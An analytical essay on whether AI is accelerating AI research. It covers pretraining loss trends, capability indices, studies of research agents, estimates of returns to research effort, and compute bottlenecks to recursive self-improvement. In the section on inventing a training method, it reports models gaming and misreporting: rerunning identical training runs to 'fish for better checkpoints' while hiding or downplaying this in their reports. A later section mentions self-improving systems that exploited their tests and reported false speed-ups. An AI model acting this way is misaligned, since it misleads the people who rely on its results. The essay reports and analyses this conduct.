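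Suppose a company uses 1% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. It can increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only about doubling the total computing power it uses for training. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total. If the total triples every year, the next hundredfold increase will take more than four years. Models would improve unusually fast during the first hundredfold increase, then return to roughly their old pace. They would reach each level of ability earlier than on the old trend, but this speedup would not cause further speedups.

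METR's finding that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster seems to count against this explanation, but does not rule it out. Reinforcement learning compute could have grown at a constant, fast rate for years before it made a visible difference. At tenfold a year, it would rise from 0.1% of pretraining compute to 1%, then 10%, then 100%. If its effect depends on its size relative to pretraining, most of the benefit would arrive in the last year or two.

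A temporary boost from reinforcement learning should eventually fade, but there was little sign of this by late 2025. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro fourteen months later, with no obvious flattening. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached 27 hours for the best public models. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, which implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but it shows no sign of a slowdown. Either the boost from reinforcement learning has lasted a long time or something else has replaced it.

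### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is one candidate measure of AI progress. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), used *Perplexity and Intelligence* to publish the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. He argued that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so progress at prediction is central to progress in AI. OpenAI hopes that laboratories will use the measure to agree on limits to development.

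The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the score depends on the probability it gave to "chocolate". For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 10% adds 2.3. Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

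OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main losses, from which the other columns follow:

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
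| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% |

METR then fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). In this fit, which leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, each increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should have slowed the decline.

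But the sevenfold figure compares 2026 with a period in which OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception, and GPT-5.5 later scored about the same, so some of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI back to a loss it had already reached. If the loss went from 0.99 to 0.76 over roughly four years, it fell by an average of 0.058 a year. The pace since February is less than three times that.

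The blogger gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the break without assuming that AI helped. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its scaling problems, it could apply all of those improvements together and use computing power that it previously couldn't use well. According to gw, the following months left enough time for two or three successively larger training runs. gw thinks any other explanation has to do better than this one, and criticises METR for omitting it from its analysis. The timing fits well, and it would be surprising if AI had suddenly become useful for pretraining research in the same month that OpenAI cleared its backlog of improvements.

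AI may still have helped OpenAI solve its pretraining problems or carry out the larger training runs. But OpenAI wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one AI has brought in mathematics, could conceivably come "as soon as 2027". This suggests that the company did not think AI had already caused one.

Missing data make the cause harder to identify. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also discuss what further data would help. Even if the sevenfold figure is correct, AI's contribution can't be separated from that of extra chips without those data.

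Mowshowitz also worries that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that uses fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict. If the new one needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 0.96 without any change in how well it predicted the code. An uncorrected chart would then make earlier progress look slower than it was and the later speed-up look larger. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

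### Why a bend in the loss did not bend the indices

Kaplan notes that OpenAI's loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it helps separate the two stages of training. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while benchmark scores began to rise faster. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning caused the break of 2024. Because the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, that stage also cannot explain why the loss began to fall so quickly in 2026.

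If better pretraining also raises benchmark scores, their rise should have sped up again in 2026. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough idea of how much. Among open-weight reasoning models (which anyone can download) with equal pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores (interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that lower loss accounts for about half of normal progress. If that half became seven times as fast and the rest stayed the same, overall progress would be about four times as fast.

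OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend, but Epoch AI's index and METR's own index, MCI, do not break from theirs. On 5 December, METR suggested that this could be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a research note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

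The hypothesis fits OpenAI's history. From 2024 to 2025 its models may have improved mainly by learning to reason for longer, which raises benchmark scores but leaves the loss unchanged. In 2026 pretraining began improving again, perhaps as the gains from longer reasoning were shrinking. Scores could then have kept rising at the same rate even though the source of progress had changed. Ivanov's figure also may not apply to OpenAI, since Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for any closed models.

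### Equal steps on an unequal scale

Lewis's objection that no measure of capability has equal units applies to all of these charts. Lewis compares a capability index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. Pretraining loss is more like reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. At the 2024 break, for example, progress accelerated by 90% on Epoch AI's index but by 40% on METR's time horizon, although both cover mostly the same models and period.

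The sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss also depends on the scale. Suppose the typical loss was 0.90 before the break and 0.82 after it. Measured in perplexity instead of its logarithm, the speed-up would be about 6.5. It is also possible to measure progress by effective compute, using a standard scaling law:

L = F + A / C^α

C is effective compute, A and α are constants, and F is the floor on the loss, which exists because some of the text is unpredictable. The growth rate of effective compute rose more than eightfold if F is 0.4 and nearly tenfold if F is 0.6. The exact number means little, but each of these scales shows a large break.

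Smooth rescaling can straighten a gradual curve but can't remove a sharp bend, so a change of scale matters less for such a bend than Lewis's argument might suggest. If a smooth function f converts index scores S into a truer measure of capability, the slopes on either side of the bend become f′(S) × b₁ and f′(S) × b₂. At the bend, S is the same for both lines, so f′(S) cancels and the ratio of the slopes is still b₂/b₁.

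Nobody can measure the slopes exactly at the bend, so METR's comparison for Anthropic uses more than a year and a half of models before October 2025 and about a year after it. The later models all have higher scores. If a point in the upper part of the scale represents a third less progress than one in the lower part, the speed-up of 1.9 falls to about 1.3. "Twice as fast" therefore describes the change in index scores, and the claim that Anthropic sped up at all is better supported than the claim that its pace doubled. Distortions in the scale are a bigger problem for detecting gradual changes. If the same amount of progress instead adds fewer points near the top of the scale, Google's progress could have been speeding up slowly for two years and still look constant.

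Comparing laboratories partly tests whether a quirk of the scale caused the bends. If it did, each laboratory's line should bend at the same score. nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's line bent in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, at much higher scores, which suggests that the speedups were real and happened at different times. But this does not answer Lewis's other point that developers choose benchmarks with current models in mind and train their models on similar tasks. Two measures may therefore speed up together because of the same change in training and testing, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it seems.

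### How Google's line can be straight while Anthropic's bends

The starting dates may explain much of the disagreement. Google's two-year record begins around October 2024, after the industry-wide speedup that Epoch AI found. METR's baseline for Anthropic begins in March 2024, when, according to nostalgebraist, Anthropic had not yet received its boost from large-scale reinforcement learning. Google may have improved steadily at the faster pace while Anthropic went from the slower pace to the faster one. Both could now be improving at a similar rate.

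This would also explain why the pace of improvement in the industry's best scores does not seem to have doubled twice. nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI led after it sped up in 2024, and that Anthropic caught up after its own speed-up. The best score belongs to whichever company is ahead, so a laboratory can speed up a lot without changing the overall trend much. But Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, and it remained faster afterwards. If Anthropic stays in front and keeps its current pace, the industry's trend should become steeper as well.

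The companies also use different indices, and no one has put their unreleased models on a common scale. When METR included other developers' models in its analysis, its estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Epoch AI's result for WeirdML shows that the choice of tests can determine whether a break appears. Such choices of models and tests could explain a difference between 1 and 1.4, but a difference between 1 and 2 is much harder to explain this way.

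Public measures can lag behind real progress because they leave out unreleased models. Suppose a company used to release its models two months after finishing them and, a year later, waits six months. The models it releases during that year represent only eight months of work, so its public progress will look a third slower than its real progress. A true 1.5-fold speed-up would not show up at all. METR avoided this problem at Anthropic by dating models from when employees could use them, but public benchmarks generally have to use release dates.

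AI's effect may also have reached the companies at different times. OpenAI's agents did not do more than one working day of work for each day a researcher worked until June 2026, and Google's October report came out before Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the laboratory's recent gains. If coding agents caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, Google and OpenAI should speed up too as they come to rely on agents as much as Anthropic does. If Google's pace of progress doubled in the autumn of 2026, its best model would be about 14 points above its old trend line by the autumn of 2027 on a scale like Epoch AI's. An unusually good model or a noisy score would be unlikely to explain a gap that large.

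## Whether AI can do the research and not only the engineering

Coding agents can speed up a laboratory only to a limited extent if people still have to choose the questions, invent the methods and decide which results to trust. Most tests of AI leave out these tasks because they are hard to grade. Two 2026 studies tried to measure them, and in both the agents managed the engineering but did poorly at the research.

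### Answering the question of an unpublished paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same problems, graded the results. Earlier studies sent AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, which is less informative. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

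One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given a new kind of data. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 at a high reasoning setting in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer and delegate work to other agents. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credit for AI chips, and five days, which the researchers extended to six.

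The graders rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the detection paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who worked on the original persona paper, called the experimental choices "bizarre" and thought the agent had made them after seeing the results. The personality traits the paper studied looked hand-picked, and one of its measures might have been circular. Viet Nguyen, who graded the detection paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Both graders found the writing very hard to follow. Both papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

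The agents had started well, with ideas similar to the human authors' early ones. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and quickly gave up on the ambitious ones. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detection agent discarded six approaches in fourteen hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than a hundred hours left. An AI reviewer that the agents could consult rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

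The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, and people had to step in for only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software to check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor research. The model found a more realistic dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

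Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. NeurIPS rejects most human submissions too, so a rejection alone would be weak evidence. The agents' failure to use their time and money is stronger evidence, because a competent researcher with a weak draft and a hundred spare hours would usually try something else.

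### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's test had a numerical score, which removes some of the doubt about the grading. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training a model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The comparison was with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. If B is the score of the best existing method supplied, H the score with SDPO and A the score with the AI's method, the AI achieved this share of the human gain:

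(A − B) / (H − B)

Sol's share was 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. At equal training time, the share fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even this result by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. The best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents readily reported negative results. The difference may be that Epoch AI's agents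 had a numerical score to improve.

By the time Epoch AI published the results, newer models had come out, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't match it even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a difficult idea as well as finding one. Tracking progress with this test is hard because Epoch AI will need an invention that each new generation of models hasn't seen.

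SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success, and most human attempts to invent a training method fail. Fable 5's result may also understate what Anthropic's internal models can do, because Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

### Longer tasks, and whether they resemble research

METR's measurements give a more favourable picture. The time horizon comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, who used software and research-engineering tasks. For each model, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

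p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, p is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon completes 80% of tasks that take a person just under seven hours and 20% of those that take 108 hours.

The main criticism is that the tasks are unrealistic. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how often the results are treated as a sign that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, reports that one of METR's authors has defended the central findings. METR replies that models did worse on messier tasks in the 2025 study but improved on them at a similar rate. It also argues that because growth is exponential, even a large error in the measured horizon makes little difference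 to the forecast dates. If the true horizon for real work is a tenth of the measured one, models are 3.3 doublings behind the chart. That is almost two years at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported, and one year at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of tasks, gives some support to this reply. It estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 12 hours on METR's tasks, but its doubling time of 4.8 months is similar to METR's. However, both sets consist of tasks with clear scores. If horizons for open-ended research grow more slowly, their lag behind the chart will get longer each year, and the argument about a constant error won't apply.

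The estimates have also become less precise as models have become too capable for the tasks. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would take to do them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the estimate depended heavily on how it treated suspect runs. R&D World reports that discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of its figures for the model robust.

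METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks for its report of 20 November. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported applies to the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. The models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

The models still did badly on some of these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its staff's job, and that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is closer to AI research than grading arguments is, and the result supports what Kirgis and colleagues found with stronger models than theirs.

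### Choosing the next step

Much of research judgement consists of small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes these decisions, using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, gave several Claude models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, chose between each proposal and what the researcher did. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and that of Mythos Preview, a model about five months newer, 64% of the time.

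The 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic had chosen moments when they went wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a share w of all decisions were detours, Claude would win half of the comparisons overall when

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.5

which gives a w of about 68%. Researchers would have to go wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions before Claude's suggestions were better overall. But a researcher can ask for a suggestion and ignore it, so even an adviser who is usually worse can save time by catching some of the detours.

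The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score alone, since Anthropic used the same moments for both models. It suggests that judgement about next steps is improving along with coding. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude also judged those results, and staff may have changed which tasks they gave it. Neither result covers the larger decisions that the agents in the NeurIPS study failed at, such as whether to abandon a whole line of work.

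### Why tasks with checkable answers fall first

If a program can grade a model's attempts, a company can use millions of them for reinforcement learning at little cost. A person might grade a few research proposals a day, and may not know for months whether a proposal was good.

A checker also helps after training. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. With a perfect checker and 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Without a checker, someone who picks one of the hundred answers at random has a 5% chance of picking a correct one. Imperfect checkers help much less. If the checker passes every correct answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones, only about a third of the answers it passes will be correct.

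This explanation fits the tasks on which AI has improved most. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, which grades each repair using the software project's own tests. Anthropic also asks each new Claude to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is and do not apply to real training runs.

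Agents can even design their own experiments when they have a good metric to aim at. In another Anthropic project, agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

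A score isn't enough if it is slow to measure, noisy or easy to game. Epoch AI's task had a score, but each measurement took a training run and the results varied by chance. *How Does AI "Teach Itself"?*, by the Chinese technology blogger Capybara in Silicon Valley (2026), describes several self-improving systems that exploited their tests, including one that reported false speed-ups. The blogger concludes that hidden tests prevent this better than instructions not to cheat.

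AI reviewers might eventually grade open-ended research. The AI reviewer in the NeurIPS study rejected every draft, as the human graders did, so a company could in principle train models to satisfy such a reviewer. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, so the result doesn't show whether this one can recognise good research.

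### AI-found improvements that laboratories have used

Google began using improvements found by AI before the current generation of agents appeared. Its AlphaEvolve system, announced in May 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also simplified a circuit that Google planned to use in a coming AI chip, and made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster.

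The faster calculation cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so by Amdahl's law it had taken up only about 5% of that time. At Google's scale, 1% is worth a lot of money, but it is a compute multiplier of only about 1.01. About eighteen such gains would equal one of the 1.2 multipliers that Amodei says companies regularly find.

More recent cases involve larger pieces of work, but the gains are less clear. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of it in the 81-page report that accompanied the models, and saving labour does not show that the model found a better training method. In July the start-up Weco reported that one agent had spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and that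 the result beat a version engineers had tuned for two years. Weco describes this improvement to a research tool as only the first level of self-improvement.

### How far a laboratory can get on checkable tasks

Anthropic argues that a laboratory can make a lot of progress without major new ideas. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic thinks Claude now does this kind of work well. Even if Claude never develops good research taste, each person could direct far more work than before.

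This is plausible for the parts of AI research that already have reliable measures of success. A program can check whether new code gives the same answer in less time, and a change to pretraining can be judged by whether it lowers the loss for a given amount of compute. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research, and that the skills they tested may not be the ones that matter most.

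But the scores that matter most to a laboratory come from large experiments, which are expensive because they need scarce chips. Small experiments can't always replace them, since a change that works in a tiny model may fail in a large one. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) raises a similar problem for science in general: agents may produce ideas faster than anyone can validate them. Researchers who can judge in advance which ideas deserve a large experiment would become more valuable.

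Laboratories also have to decide what to measure, and notice when a higher benchmark score doesn't mean a more useful model. METR's staff make such judgments when they design evaluations, and models could not yet help them. Even if people keep making these judgments, AI could speed up research several times over, because one person can direct many agents. A much larger speedup would require models that can choose good measures themselves, or experiments that use so few resources that poor choices waste little.

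## Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

If AI could do every part of the research, progress would become faster, but it would not necessarily keep getting faster. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out, the remaining ideas may get harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them, so machines designing better machines would not necessarily set off the explosion that Good took for granted. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore separates the initial jump in pace, when AI takes over the research, from how the pace changes as the improved AI continues the work. A laboratory could make a tenfold jump and then slow down, or make a small jump and then keep accelerating.

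### The returns to research effort

Progress after the jump depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Software efficiency is how much a laboratory can get out of a fixed stock of chips.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. With twice the labour, it therefore takes

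2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before and takes 0.71 times as long, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress fades. At exactly 1, the pace stays constant.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an r of 2 gives four doublings in less than a year, while an r of 0.7 gives two in about ten and a half months and a third eight months later. With an r of 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 15.4 months, which is impossible, so returns must fall below 1 at some point. Nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

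### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency grows by a factor a each year and effort by a factor b, then r = ln(a) / ln(b). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes both factors to be about three, which makes r equal to 1. But it also lists very different estimates of how fast efficiency grows. With effort still tripling each year, they imply:

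| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining of small models) | 0.37 | 3.3 times |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1.0 | the same |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 0.7 times |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in a 2025 Forethought paper that r is probably above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals were wide: 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2. Only the third interval excludes values below 1, at which the speed-up would fade.

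Chan, Winter and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates to see how fast progress could become under full automation (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). They calculated that each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last, and that the pace of progress would reach ten times today's in about a year and a half.

This calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, since researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, the same average r of about 1.4 would make each doubling take 82% as long as the one before, and progress would take nearly two years to become ten times as fast. That would still be extremely fast, so the result depends much more on whether r is above 1 than on this assumption.

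Estimates of r from historical data could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues note that research effort and computing power grew together in the past, so some gains credited to better methods may have depended on larger training runs. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who published papers in each area, which misses work in neighbouring fields.

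With a single r, more copies of a model also count as equivalent to a better model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates returns to efficiency from returns to capability. Efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, and capability increases the share of research tasks AI can do. Improving efficiency alone leaves progress limited by the tasks that still need people, while a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves. The loop sustains itself only if both returns exceed 1, but AI never has to automate every task.

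Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). At 1.07, each doubling would take about 96% as long as the one before, so progress would barely accelerate. That figure would be 233% at the low end of the efficiency interval and 66% at the high end. The loop sustained itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It never did so in the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did so 85% of the time in the 20% with the fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training, so the real chance is probably lower than 49%.

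*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines instead whether the loop was already strong enough in 2026 to sustain acceleration. It estimates that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. If AI had no effect on researchers' productivity then and had quadrupled it by the spring, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4), less than the 15% threshold.

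That falls short even with a figure that is probably too generous. Staff have since reported a twelvefold uplift, but this would reach 15% per point only if the models behind it scored less than about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's newest internal models have probably gained more than that. These are averages over the whole period, however. If each point now adds more than it did in 2025, which is likely according to the paper, the latest gains could be closer to the threshold.

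### Experiments that AI labour cannot supply

AI labour could grow enormously even with no more chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses around 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If models reached expert level without needing more computing power to run than they do today, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But they would have to test their ideas on the same chips, which a few thousand people already keep fully in use.

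This matters for r because past estimates come from years when labour and experiment compute grew together. If the two count equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling labour alone raises research output by a factor of only 1.41, which halves the effective r. An r of 2 then becomes 1, which gives a constant pace. The average of 1.4 from Ho and Whitfill's estimates becomes 0.7, at which progress fades.

Better methods can also make experiments cheaper, which would restore some of the lost returns. Whether this helps enough depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* investigated this using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. A larger rise in a company's research compute per employee in response would suggest that compute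 and labour can replace each other more easily.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and human labour was 2.58. Companies bought so much more compute as its price fell that it looked like a good substitute for people. If this is right, abundant AI labour could make up for scarce chips.

The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. The price of a calculation fell, but the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as they would if researchers could not replace them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Better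 algorithms would not relieve the shortage either. They stretch the computing power for experiments and for the main training run by the same factor, so if the best experiments must keep pace with the best models, companies can run no more of them than before.

The same purchases thus have different meanings in the two versions, and the data are too poor to choose between them. There were only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, although the second version is supposed to measure the effect of changing it. Epoch AI has estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%,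 which would make the ratio nine instead of a third. The estimated elasticities would be the same for any constant ratio, but the figures for 2024 differ so much that there is little reason to believe the ratio stayed constant for ten years.

The study therefore does not settle the compute objection. The objection remains serious because small experiments sometimes give misleading results, and a self-sustaining loop would need AI to get better at learning from them.

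### Long training runs and easy ideas

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If progress were ten times as fast, improvements that now take two and a half years would arrive during a three-month run, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. In the example with an r of 2, the third doubling of efficiency takes 2.3 months, so training time would matter almost immediately. A laboratory could shorten its training runs or keep improving a finished model with further training. Chan and colleagues think both could help but say it is unclear how much.

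The formula also assumes that ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, but some improvements are available only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data. Similarly, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double its speed.

AI will probably help with some parts of training more than others. Progress could then accelerate for months before stalling at the steps AI has not improved, a pattern *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls a "growth spurt". For example, if training has two necessary steps that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the gain in efficiency to a factor of two.

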